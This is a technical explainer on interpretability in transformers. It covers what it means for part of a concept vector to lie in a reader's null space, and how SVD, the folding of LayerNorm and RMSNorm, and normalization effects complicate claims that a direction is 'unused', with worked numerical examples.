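# Null spaces that depend on the reader and the input in transformers

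## What it means to call part of a concept vector unused

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that stands for a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. Researchers use null spaces to split a concept vector into a part that affects the output of some piece of the model and a part that doesn't. They often then treat the second part as unused by the whole model. In transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, this is usually wrong, because a part that doesn't affect one layer's output may affect another's, and a change that has no effect on a layer's output for one input may have an effect for a different input.

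### The residual stream and its readers

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to a given layer. Here, h denotes that sum.

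A reader is anything that takes h as input. Each attention head, which moves information between token positions, contains three readers. Its query and key maps together set how strongly one position draws on another, and its value map sets what the first position receives from the second. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, is also a reader. So is the unembedding, the matrix that converts the last layer's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. It often helps to treat all later layers as a single reader whose output is the logits. Researchers can also attach their own readers, called probes.

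*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the vocabulary of reading and writing. It notes that layers can send different information to different later layers by storing it in different subspaces of the residual stream, and that a single head works with a comparatively small subspace. So even in this very linear view of a transformer, it is normal for one reader not to use information that another depends on.

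### Concept vectors

A concept vector w can be used as a probe or as a steering vector. As a probe, it gives a score, the dot product w·h, which should be high when the concept is present. As a steering vector, it pushes the model toward the concept. Sadeghi and Becker do this by replacing h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength.

The best vector for steering is not always the best for probing. A common choice for steering is the mean difference, which is the average state on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A good probe also corrects for how much the states vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker compared a continuous range of directions between these two in three models, holding the side effect on unrelated text equal. The best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference, and they differed from the best for probing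 in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A vector that detects a concept well may therefore include a part that has little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, removed such parts by restricting probes to the directions to which the output was most sensitive on average. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. It is reasonable to want to split a concept vector, but the conclusions people draw from the split are a problem.

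### Null spaces and the usual split

The null space of a matrix W is the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a v to any vector h doesn't change W's output, since W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a matrix that keeps the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional vector and drops the third. Its null space is the third axis, so it maps both (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −40) to (2, 1).

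Null directions need not lie along an axis. Let W = (1 1), which adds up two coordinates, and let the concept vector be v = (3, 1). The usual split is v = v_read + v_null, where v_null lies in the null space and v_read is perpendicular to it:

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

W maps v to 4, and all of that 4 comes from (2, 2), because W maps v_null = (1, −1) to 0. This doesn't show that the model leaves v_null unused, since another reader may use it. Suppose the model also contains a reader W′ = (1 −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first. W′ maps (1, −1) to 2 and (2, 2) to 0, so it uses only the part of v that W discards. Both readers are linear, so this can happen without any nonlinearity.

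### Four claims of rising strength

A reader r ignores a change d at a state h when r(h + d) = r(h). Experiments usually accept a small difference, in which case the claim should state the tolerance. A claim that a component is "ignored" may apply to one reader, one state and one size of change, or to a range of any of these. The difference can be seen in a toy reader with a single input, r(x) = ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output stays at 0 until x passes 1, then increases by the same amount as x. One unit of a feed-forward layer can behave this way.

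**The local claim** is that very small changes along d have no first-order effect on r's output at one input. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the reader's output at h, so for small ε, r(h + εd) ≈ r(h) + εJd. The claim holds if Jd = 0, which means that d lies in the null space of J. The toy reader's slope is 0 at x = 0, so the claim holds there for every change. At x = 2 the slope is 1, so the claim holds only for a change of zero.

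Real models show a similar dependence on the input. Shafran and Geva computed Jacobians of the logits in four models, for 50 concepts. At any one input, the output was sensitive mainly to a small share of directions. The direction that best promoted a given concept changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the best direction from one context was used in another, its alignment with the concept was at most 40% of that of the best direction there. This is indirect evidence about null spaces, because it follows only the single best direction at each input. The contexts must also have something in common, because the averaged directions used for the improved probes helped. Still, a null space computed at one prompt can't be assumed to hold at others without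 checking them.

**The fixed-size claim** is that r(h + d) = r(h) for a change d of the size applied. At x = 0, a change of 0.6 has no effect on the toy reader's output, but a change of 1.2 gives an output of 0.2, even though the Jacobian there is zero. The fixed-size claim does not imply the local one either, because a shift of 2π leaves sin x unchanged while most smaller shifts do not. The fixed-size claim is stronger than the local one only if it also covers every smaller change in the same direction, which is the version worth testing.

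**The set-wide claim** is that r ignores d at every state in a stated set. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give it a formal definition. For a function ψ and a set of states X, the behavioral null space is

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

The behavioral null space depends on X, the set of states considered. For the toy reader, a change of 0.6 belongs to it if X runs from −1 to 0.4. If X extends to 0.5, the change no longer belongs, because 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 gives an output of 0.1. If X contains all numbers, only the zero change belongs. When a claim is tested on a hundred prompts, X is the set of states from those prompts, and applying the claim to any other state is extrapolation.

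The choice of ψ also matters. Grant and colleagues observe that when ψ stands for all later layers together, a change in the behavioral null space does not affect the final output but may still alter what an intermediate layer computes.

**The whole-model claim** is that no reader in the model responds to d. It excludes outside probes, because a researcher can build a probe that responds to any nonzero direction. This is the claim that "the model does not use it" most naturally suggests, and it is the hardest to satisfy. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a subspace of GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that no later component responds to. They found none, because the query matrices of the later attention heads alone, taken together, read every direction.

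Makelov and colleagues narrowed the question to one task and three heads to get a usable split between the used and unused parts of a concept vector. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". The three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream that carries the order in which the two names appeared, and swapped its value between sentences that differed only in that order. Swapping along the full direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7% on average, where anything over 100% means that the preference reversed. The cut was 127.5% when they swapped along only the part that the three heads' query matrices read, and 13.9% when they swapped along the part in those matrices' null space. The null-space swap flipped the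 answer in only 0.4% of cases. Other heads in the later layers read the same stream and are an obvious route for this modest effect.

### Why ignored changes need not form a space

Despite its name, the behavioral null space of a nonlinear reader need not be a vector space. An ordinary null space is closed under addition and scaling, so adding two members or multiplying one by any number gives another member. The toy reader's behavioral null space at x = 0 fails both conditions. The reader ignores a change of 0.6, but adding two such changes brings x to 1.2 and the output to 0.2. It also ignores a change of −5 but responds to a change of 5, which is −5 multiplied by −1.

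If r ignores d₁ and d₂ at every possible state, then r(h + d₁ + d₂) = r(h + d₁) = r(h), so r also ignores their sum. The first equality requires r to ignore d₂ at the state h + d₁. If r is only known to ignore d₂ on a limited set of states, h + d₁ may lie outside that set, and the equality may fail. Testing several components one at a time therefore doesn't show that they can all be removed together, and the ignored directions may not form a subspace onto which activations can be projected.

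### What is linear and what is not

The linear picture is partly right, because each reader begins with a matrix. Ignoring normalization, the rescaling of h that comes before most readers, a reader has the form r(h) = g(Wh), where g may be nonlinear. If Wd = 0, then r(h + d) = g(Wh + Wd) = g(Wh) = r(h), for every state h and however large d is. The null space of W is therefore a vector space of changes that never affect the reader's output. It may not include every change that leaves the output the same at a particular state. For example, the toy reader's first matrix is the number 1, whose null space contains only zero, yet at x = 0 no change up to 1 affects the output.

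Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". They were studying small models without feed-forward layers, and in a footnote they treated normalization as a constant factor that one can fold into the neighboring matrix. However, changing h can change that factor.

The computer scientist John Hewitt answers the broader claim in a note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A late state is indeed a plain sum of everything that earlier layers added. Now add a vector v at layer q. If the sum gave real leverage, the state at a later layer would be the old state plus v, or plus some simple function of v. It is neither. The layers after q now receive a different input, so they add different things, and the stream becomes

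new state = old state + v + (changes in what every layer after q adds)

The last term depends on v through the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers, normalization, and attention to other positions. Hewitt notes that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, because its current state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. A reader that starts with a matrix "is no more linear for it".

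This argument is about guarantees, and Hewitt leaves room for additive methods that work in practice. The unembedding is the easiest case, because almost nothing nonlinear follows it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats normalization plus unembedding as an approximately linear reader and applies it to a steering vector alone. Across 24 families of binary concepts, steering was stronger when the concept was more linearly accessible to this reader. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) supports a different kind of linearity, in which a linear map can reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly for one given input. But the map changes with the input, so one that reproduces the output at h need not predict the output at h + d.

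### Being used and being able to have an effect

"Unused" is ambiguous in a second way, even in a linear network. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units. It takes a number x, computes the hidden vector h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

| Hidden unit | Varies with the input | Changing it alters the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | no |
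| h₂ | no, always 0 | yes |
| h₃ | yes | yes |

Only h₃ carries the signal, but the other two units might seem unused for different reasons. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because changing its value never changes the output. They call h₂ dormant because swapping in its values from other natural inputs has almost no effect, although some other value would have a large effect. Setting either unit to zero is harmless, and so is adding 1 to h₁, but adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2. A dormant component can therefore be treated as unused when deleting it, but not when steering along it.

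A disconnected unit and a dormant unit can also combine to change the output. Suppose x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1). Replacing the component of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from a run where x = 3 changes h to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3, the same output as setting x to 3. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two runs, and the dormant unit turned it into output, though neither unit affects the output when the network runs undisturbed. Because the disconnected unit h₁ tracks x perfectly, activity that tracks a concept is weak evidence that the network uses that activity. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which disputes other parts of the analysis, likewise holds that activations alone cannot support strong causal claims.

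A component can vary with the input and feed into the output yet have no net effect on it. Grant and colleagues construct a reader y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ for a model in which h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so their contributions cancel. The sign of y, which decides the model's answer, then depends only on h₃ and h₄. At h = (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Replacing only the second coordinate with its value from another natural state, (3, 3, −1, −1), changes the output to 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and flips the answer. An experimenter could easily take this as proof that h₂ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, because it requires either two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other or inputs confined to few enough dimensions to have the same effect.

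## Finding what one reader's weights ignore

The first check on a claim that a component is unused uses only the model's weights and doesn't require running the model. A reader ignores any change to h that lies in the null space of its input matrix W. This check treats the number that normalization divides h by as a constant, although changing h can change that number.

### The matrix to decompose

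A claim that a component is ignored can be checked only if it is about one map, such as the key map of one head. "Layer 9 ignores this component" is too vague, because layer 9 contains query, key and value maps as well as a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 small, the key map of one head is a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns, one column for each coordinate of the residual stream. Its 64 outputs make up the key.

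GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to h before multiplying by W, so the matrix that acts on h differs slightly from the one stored in the model file. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of h's coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and adds a learned bias. The notes *further comments*, written for TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers' internals, explain how to fold the learned scale into the reader by multiplying each column of W by the scale of its coordinate.

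Biases don't matter here, because they add the same constant to the output with or without the change. *Beyond Components* (2025) includes them by giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so that one matrix holds both weights and biases. This makes it easier to put attention and feed-forward layers in the same format, but the enlarged matrix has a null space with one extra dimension. Some vectors in that null space change the constant coordinate, which no change to the residual stream can do.

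Subtracting the mean removes the direction in which all coordinates rise equally, called the mean direction below. For example, (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) both become (−2, −1, 3), so every reader after this step receives the same input. The mean direction therefore has no effect on any reader in GPT-2. Subtracting each row's mean from that row builds this into the folded matrix. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction, so only the scale needs folding. The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* gives the settings for both cases.

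These steps matter because LayerNorm can change a vector's direction. Its learned scale stretches some coordinates more than others, which can turn the vector, and subtracting the mean can turn it too. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves LayerNorm out on the grounds that it changes only magnitudes, but that is true only of the division.

### Splitting the concept vector

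The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁b₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂b₂a₂ᵀ + … + σᵣbᵣaᵣᵀ

The a's are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, the b's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output, and each singular value σ is a positive number. Applied to a change d, the matrix gives

Wd = σ₁(a₁·d)b₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·d)bᵣ

So W takes the component of d along each a, multiplies it by the matching σ, and outputs the result along the matching b. The a's span the row space, which contains everything W reads, and the vectors perpendicular to all of them make up the null space. For a concept vector v, the sum of its projections on the a's is v_read, and the remainder is v_null.

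Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a reader has two outputs, with no subtraction of the mean. The learned scales are (1, 2, ½). Folding them in changes the reader's matrix as follows:

| | Stored matrix | Folded matrix |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (4, 2, 4) | (4, 4, 2) |
| Second row | (1, −1, 4) | (1, −2, 2) |
| Null space | multiples of (2, −2, −1) | multiples of (2, −1, −2) |

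The two folded rows happen to be perpendicular, so the decomposition needs no computer. The singular values are the rows' lengths, 6 and 3, and the input directions are (2, 2, 1)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. A concept vector v = (5, −1, 1) then splits into

(5, −1, 1) = (3, 0, 3) + (2, −1, −2)

The folded matrix maps both v and (3, 0, 3) to (18, 9), and it maps (2, −1, −2) to zero. The reader maps (2, −2, −1) to (−2, 4), but someone who forgot to fold would have reported that vector as ignored.

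Conventions differ on which side of the matrix the input goes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the combined value and output matrix of each head in CLIP, a model that links images and text. It writes the stream vector to the left of the matrix, so the head reads along the left singular vectors and writes along the right ones. The equation above puts the vector on the right, which swaps these roles. Confusing the two sets of singular vectors causes no software warning, because both have the width of the residual stream.

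Singular value decomposition (SVD) orders directions by how strongly the reader responds to them, but each direction need not represent a concept. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists recent work that applies SVD to attention and feed-forward weights, including a study of how well the singular vectors of attention matrices correspond to feature directions in the activations.

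### Counting the ignored dimensions

A matrix with k rows has rank at most k, so its null space in a residual stream of width d has at least d − k dimensions. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives a width of 768 and twelve heads, which makes 64 dimensions per head. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 8B model with a width of 4,096, 32 query heads, eight key-value heads and a feed-forward width of 14,336. A configuration file for a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Hugging Face gives the same figures and a head size of 128.

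| Model | Reader or readers | Rows | Dimensions ignored, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | one key map | 64 | 704 |
| GPT-2 small | three query maps | 192 | 576 |
| GPT-2 small | all twelve key maps in a layer | 768 | only the mean direction |
| GPT-2 small | feed-forward input matrix | 3,072 | only the mean direction |
| Llama-3.1-8B | one key map | 128 | 3,968 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all key and value maps in a layer | 2,048 | 2,048 |
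| Llama-3.1-8B | all query maps in a layer | 4,096 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | feed-forward input matrices | 28,672 | 0 |

These are minimums, because a matrix ignores more directions if some of its rows are linear combinations of others. This has probability zero with random weights, so one can generally expect the minimum. But training could produce such rows, and only decomposing the actual weights can show whether it did. The 28,672 rows for Llama's feed-forward layer come from its two input matrices, which have 14,336 rows each.

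On average, a random vector has 704/768, or 92%, of its squared length in the null space of a GPT-2 small head's key map, so finding most of a concept vector there is unsurprising. Makelov and colleagues give a similar baseline for their three name-mover heads. A random vector would have about half its length in the combined row space of the heads' query maps, since √(192/768) = ½. In the three-dimensional example, v_null contributes 9 of v's squared length of 27. A random vector would also have a third of its squared length in the null space on average, so v's share there is no larger than expected by chance.

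The keys and values of a Llama-3.1-8B layer together ignore at least half of the stream. Attention carries information from one token position to others only through keys and values, so this layer's attention can't pass on a component in the ignored half. The queries and the feed-forward layer at the same position can still read all of that half, and the feed-forward layer may respond by writing something that the next layer's keys and values read.

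### The null space that several readers share

The changes that two readers both ignore form the intersection of their null spaces. We can find this intersection by stacking the readers' matrices vertically and decomposing the result once, because the stacked matrix maps a change d to zero exactly when every matrix in the stack does.

Adding a reader can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. In the three-dimensional example, a second reader with the single row (1, 1, 0) ignores a whole plane on its own, but it maps (2, −1, −2) to 1, so the two readers share no ignored direction. Similarly, in Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of one layer leave at least 2,048 dimensions unread, but those of two layers have 4,096 rows in total, which is generically enough to read every dimension.

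A null space shared by all the readers looks very unlikely, given how many there are. One layer of GPT-2 small has 2,304 rows of query, key and value weights and 3,072 rows of feed-forward weights, seven times as many as the stream has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 34,816 such rows per layer, or 8.5 times the width. For a direction to go unread, every one of those rows would have to be perpendicular to it. The mean direction in GPT-2 meets this condition because LayerNorm removes it before any of the matrices act. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before dividing, so this direction doesn't affect the divisor either. It is the one exception to Makelov and colleagues' finding that the later query matrices together read every direction.

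Removing what each reader responds to, one reader at a time, is not a substitute for stacking, because a later removal can restore what an earlier one took out. For example, with the readers (1, 0) and (1, 1), removing the part of the vector (1, 2) that the first reader responds to leaves (0, 2). Removing the part of (0, 2) that the second responds to leaves (−1, 1), which the first reader maps to −1. Stacking the two readers shows immediately that zero is the only vector they both ignore.

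If a component lay in the null space of every later reader, it would not affect the logits. Each later layer would write what it would have written without the component, and the component would reach the next layer unchanged. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a component that some readers respond to may still leave the logits unchanged if their responses cancel.

Hewitt points out in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that a feed-forward layer ignores anything outside the span of its matrix, but that nothing lies outside the span when the matrix has full rank. People who still want to call a component unread by such a layer usually make the weaker claim that the layer responds to it only slightly.

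### Directions that a reader almost ignores

An effective null space contains the directions whose singular values fall below some tolerance. Numerical software usually has a default tolerance, but it separates zero from rounding error, which has little to do with how much a direction affects the model's output. It is more useful to choose a tolerance based on that effect.

For a key map, the cutoff σ for negligible singular values depends on how large a score change is acceptable. A head of size 64 scores the match between a query q and a key k as q·k/√64. If a component of length t lies entirely along directions with singular values of at most σ, it changes the key by at most σt and the score by at most ‖q‖σt/8. Suppose queries have lengths up to 10 and the component has length 2 after normalization. Suppose also that a score change of 0.1 is acceptable, which at one position changes the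 ratio of its attention weight to another position's by about 10%. Then σ must be at most 0.1 × 8/(10 × 2) = 0.04. If the component is twice as long, the limit is 0.02.

This calculation must include the query's length because a key map's singular values mean little on their own. Multiplying the key map by 10 and dividing the query map by 10 would make all the key map's singular values ten times larger without changing its null space or the model's behavior. TransformerLens describes queries and keys as "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms" for this reason. *SVD-Attention* (2026) avoids the problem by decomposing the product of the two matrices, whose rank can't exceed the head size. Llama 3 rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so its heads have no single product matrix. The bound above still holds because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

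A second check compares how much the component d changes the output, ‖Wd‖, with the change from many random vectors of the same length. The root-mean-square change from the random vectors is ‖d‖ times √((σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/width). Suppose the three-dimensional reader has a third output, with a singular value of 0.1 along the formerly ignored direction (2, −1, −2)/3. The component (2, −1, −2) has length 3 and now changes the output by 0.3. A random vector of length 3 typically changes it by 3 × √(45.01/3) ≈ 11.6, so the component has about 2.6% of the usual effect. The lengths must match because the effect is proportional to length. A short leftover component would look ignored next to full-length random vectors even if the reader responded to it normally.

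A direction with a small singular value can still contribute a lot to the output if the activation along it is large. If natural states have a coordinate of 200 along (2, −1, −2)/3, that coordinate contributes 200 × 0.1 = 20 to the output, while a coordinate of 3 along the reader's strongest direction contributes only 18. Adding 3 units along the weak direction would change the output by only 0.3, but deleting the natural activation there would remove a major part of the output. The tolerance should therefore depend on the size of the planned change, which is the natural activation for a deletion and the steering vector for steering. Even a near-zero response from one matrix can mislead, since some neurons write heavily along directions that the unembedding nearly ignores and affect the output through normalization.

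### Low variance does not mean unread

Researchers sometimes look for unused directions in the activations rather than the weights. They usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. They then assume the lowest-ranked directions are unused.

A reader can ignore a high-variance direction and depend on a low-variance one. Suppose h₁ and h₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the reader computes y = 50h₂. The variances are 100 and 0.01, so PCA assigns 99.99% of the variance to h₁ and would discard h₂. But the h₁ axis is the reader's null space, and all the variation in y, which has a standard deviation of 5, comes from h₂.

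In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) divided GPT-2 small's residual stream into subspaces in several ways. They then swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between inputs that differed in one piece of information, such as the identity of the previous token. If a division is good, the effect should be concentrated in a few subspaces. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces matter equally and approaches 1 when only one matters, and they regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. Across five tests based on known circuits, their own method averaged 0.71 and random directions averaged 0.21. PCA averaged 0.38 when the highest-variance directions were assigned to the smallest subspaces, and 0.32 when the lowest-variance directions were.

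The test measures how neatly information is sorted into subspaces, so it is only indirect evidence about which directions a reader ignores. It does suggest that variance is a poor guide to function. The activations are still useful, since Huang and Hahn's method uses only activations to look for subspaces in which each state has a close neighbor.

Variance is sometimes the right thing to measure. *SVD-Attention* examines whether real inputs use the full rank of a head's query-key matrix, because removing any unused part could reduce the compute needed to run the model. Removing it is safe if the inputs stay the same. But the head may still respond to the unused directions, in which case steering along them could change the output.

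### What a probe ignores

A linear probe is a matrix with a single row, so it ignores all but one dimension, which is 767 of 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,095 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a component that lies in the probe's null space leaves the probe's score unchanged. The model may still use that component, because the probe isn't part of the model.

A probe can pick out exactly what the model discards. Suppose a statement's truth value t is 1 or −1, and the state is h = (t, t + noise). Training a probe on these states would favor h₁, which has no noise, and could give w = (1, 0). The next layer might read only the h₂ direction, which is the probe's null space, and ignore the h₁ direction that the probe uses.

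Something close to this occurs in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues studied the 3,072 hidden units of the feed-forward layer in layer 8, on a task where the model names the person receiving a gift. They searched for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the other order, then split it into the part that the layer's output matrix reads and the part it ignores. The ignored part distinguished the two orders much more clearly. A probe trained to detect name order in those units might well rely on activity that never leaves the layer.

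### Where a fixed null space is exactly right

The null space of a single linear map is the same for every input and every size of change, so no tolerance is necessary. The output matrix of a GPT-2 small feed-forward layer, for example, has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space of hidden units. The hidden units affect the rest of the model only through this matrix, so the weights are enough to prove that the whole model ignores those dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues swapped the ignored part of their direction between sentences, the model's preference for the correct name changed by 0%. Swapping the part that the matrix reads reduced the preference by 13.5%. The same argument doesn't work for a concept vector in the residual stream, because many readers share that stream.

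Even for a single matrix, only the total is guaranteed to stay the same. Grant and colleagues note that a change in the null space can alter the individual products of weights and activations that make up the total. In the three-dimensional example, the first row is (4, 4, 2) and the ignored component is (2, −1, −2), so the three products change by 8, −4 and −4. These changes cancel, but an explanation of the model that relied on one of those products would be wrong after the intervention.

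## Checking the effect of normalization

A component can lie exactly in the null space of a reader's matrix and still change the reader's output, because it changes the number that normalization divides the state by. Checking only the weights misses this effect, since it treats that number as constant. Normalization can also cancel a component that the matrix would otherwise read.

### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute

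Let n be the width of the residual stream. RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals ‖h‖/√n. The result always has length √n:

RMSNorm(h) = √n h/‖h‖

LayerNorm first removes the part of h that lies along the mean direction, which Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write as the all-ones vector **1** = (1, 1, …, 1). If h̃ is what remains, then

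LayerNorm(h) = √n h̃/‖h̃‖

As before, W includes the learned scale. These formulas leave out LayerNorm's learned bias and the small constant that code adds inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

### The direction of the state itself

The Jacobian of RMSNorm shows which very small changes it cancels. Suppose h changes by εd, where ε is small. The length of h grows by about ε(h·d)/‖h‖, so the factor 1/‖h‖ shrinks to about (1/‖h‖)(1 − ε h·d/‖h‖²). Multiplying this by √n(h + εd) and dropping terms in ε² gives

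RMSNorm(h + εd) ≈ RMSNorm(h) + ε(√n/‖h‖)(d − (h·d/‖h‖²)h)

The Jacobian is therefore

J = (√n/‖h‖)(I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of d that lies along h and keeps the rest. So the null space of J is the line through h, and it moves whenever h does. At the state (3, 4), RMSNorm cancels small changes along (3, 4) and passes on changes along (4, −3). At the state (4, −3), it does the opposite. Two states that don't lie on the same line have no canceled direction in common.

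The effect of a larger change along h depends on whether it reverses the sign of the state. Adding h doubles the state, and RMSNorm returns the same output. Adding −2h turns the state into −h and reverses the sign of every output coordinate, although the change predicted from the Jacobian is zero.

A component along h can also matter when it is added together with another component. Suppose h = (10, 0). Adding (10, 0) alone changes nothing after normalization. Adding (0, 10) alone gives (10, 10), which RMSNorm turns into (1, 1). Adding both gives (20, 10), which becomes about (1.26, 0.63), so the component along h reduces the second coordinate from 1 to 0.63. Removing that component from a steering vector because it seemed unused would make the steering stronger.

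When methods based on derivatives give wrong results, one obvious possible cause is that the derivatives vanish along h. Attribution patching, for example, uses derivatives to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the matching activation in another. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with versions of GPT-2 that divide by a constant instead of the standard deviation. On 480 prompts from the task in which the model names the person receiving a gift, attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm than with it, so most of its error in GPT-2 small probably comes from other nonlinearities.

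### The mean direction

LayerNorm has the Jacobian

J = (√n/‖h̃‖)(P − h̃h̃ᵀ/‖h̃‖²)

where P = I − **11**ᵀ/n is the matrix that subtracts the mean. It cancels small changes along two directions, h̃ and **1**. The direction h̃ differs from input to input, but **1** is always the same, and LayerNorm cancels changes along it exactly, whatever their size. This holds for every reader that comes after a LayerNorm, because the subtraction happens before the reader's matrix acts.

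RMSNorm has no such fixed direction. The vectors (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) differ only along **1**, but RMSNorm maps them to different outputs, about (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) and (0.83, 0.91, 1.21).

Natural activations in Llama have almost no component along the mean direction, **1**, so they don't show whether the model ignores it. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the states and **1**. The average was 90.01 degrees in Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, and within about a degree and a half of 90 in four of the five LayerNorm models. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101.5 degrees, where the component along **1** is about a fifth of a state's length. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant when a model runs normally. That is reasonable for natural states, but a steering vector may have a sizable component along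 **1**. In Llama, unlike in GPT-2, that component reaches the readers' matrices and also changes the divisor.

### How an unread component rescales everything else

Suppose that Wd = 0 and that d is perpendicular to h. By Pythagoras, the length of h + d is √(‖h‖² + ‖d‖²), so

W·RMSNorm(h + d) = √n(Wh + Wd)/‖h + d‖ = [‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + ‖d‖²)] × W·RMSNorm(h)

W discards d, but d has already lengthened the state, so normalization shrinks everything that W reads. The same formula holds for LayerNorm if h and d each have their mean subtracted first.

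The effect on the output is easiest to see when the reader is the unembedding and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next. If their logits differ by g, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Starting from a gap of 2, the unread component has these effects:

| Length of d relative to h | Factor on everything W reads | Logit gap | Probability of the leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
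| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 1.79 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

A local test misses this effect. For a small change εd, the factor is approximately 1 − ε²‖d‖²/(2‖h‖²), which has no first-order term in ε, so its first derivative at ε = 0 is zero. If d is as long as h, adding 1% of d changes what W reads by only 0.005%, while adding all of d changes it by 29%.

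When RMSNorm comes before the unembedding, the factor is the same for every logit, so the tokens keep their order and only the model's confidence changes. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. With LayerNorm, the learned bias adds a constant to each logit that the factor doesn't scale, so two tokens with close scores can switch order.

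Deleting an unread component has the opposite effect. If the component makes up half of h's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, deleting it multiplies everything W reads by √2. A logit gap of 2 becomes 2.83, and the leading token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.94. Adding a component can also have this effect if it points partly against h and so shortens the state. The first derivative is then nonzero, and a local test would detect the change.

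How much adding a given vector rescales a state depends on the state's length. Gupta and colleagues measured an average state length of 12 in Llama-3-8B, with a maximum of 549. Adding an unread vector of length 12, perpendicular to the state, would reduce what W reads by 29% at the average length and by about 0.02% at the maximum. In GPT-2 XL, where the average length was 237, the same vector would usually reduce it by about 0.1%. States also tend to grow longer with depth, so a component of fixed length has less effect on the scale of what later readers receive.

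At the other extreme, a very long d shrinks the rest of the reader's input to almost nothing. When d is ten times as long as h, the factor is 0.1. As d grows without limit, RMSNorm's output approaches √n d/‖d‖, which W maps to zero, so adding a vector in W's null space can shrink W's output toward zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes the same limit for a whole transformer, where residual connections also carry the steering vector toward the output.

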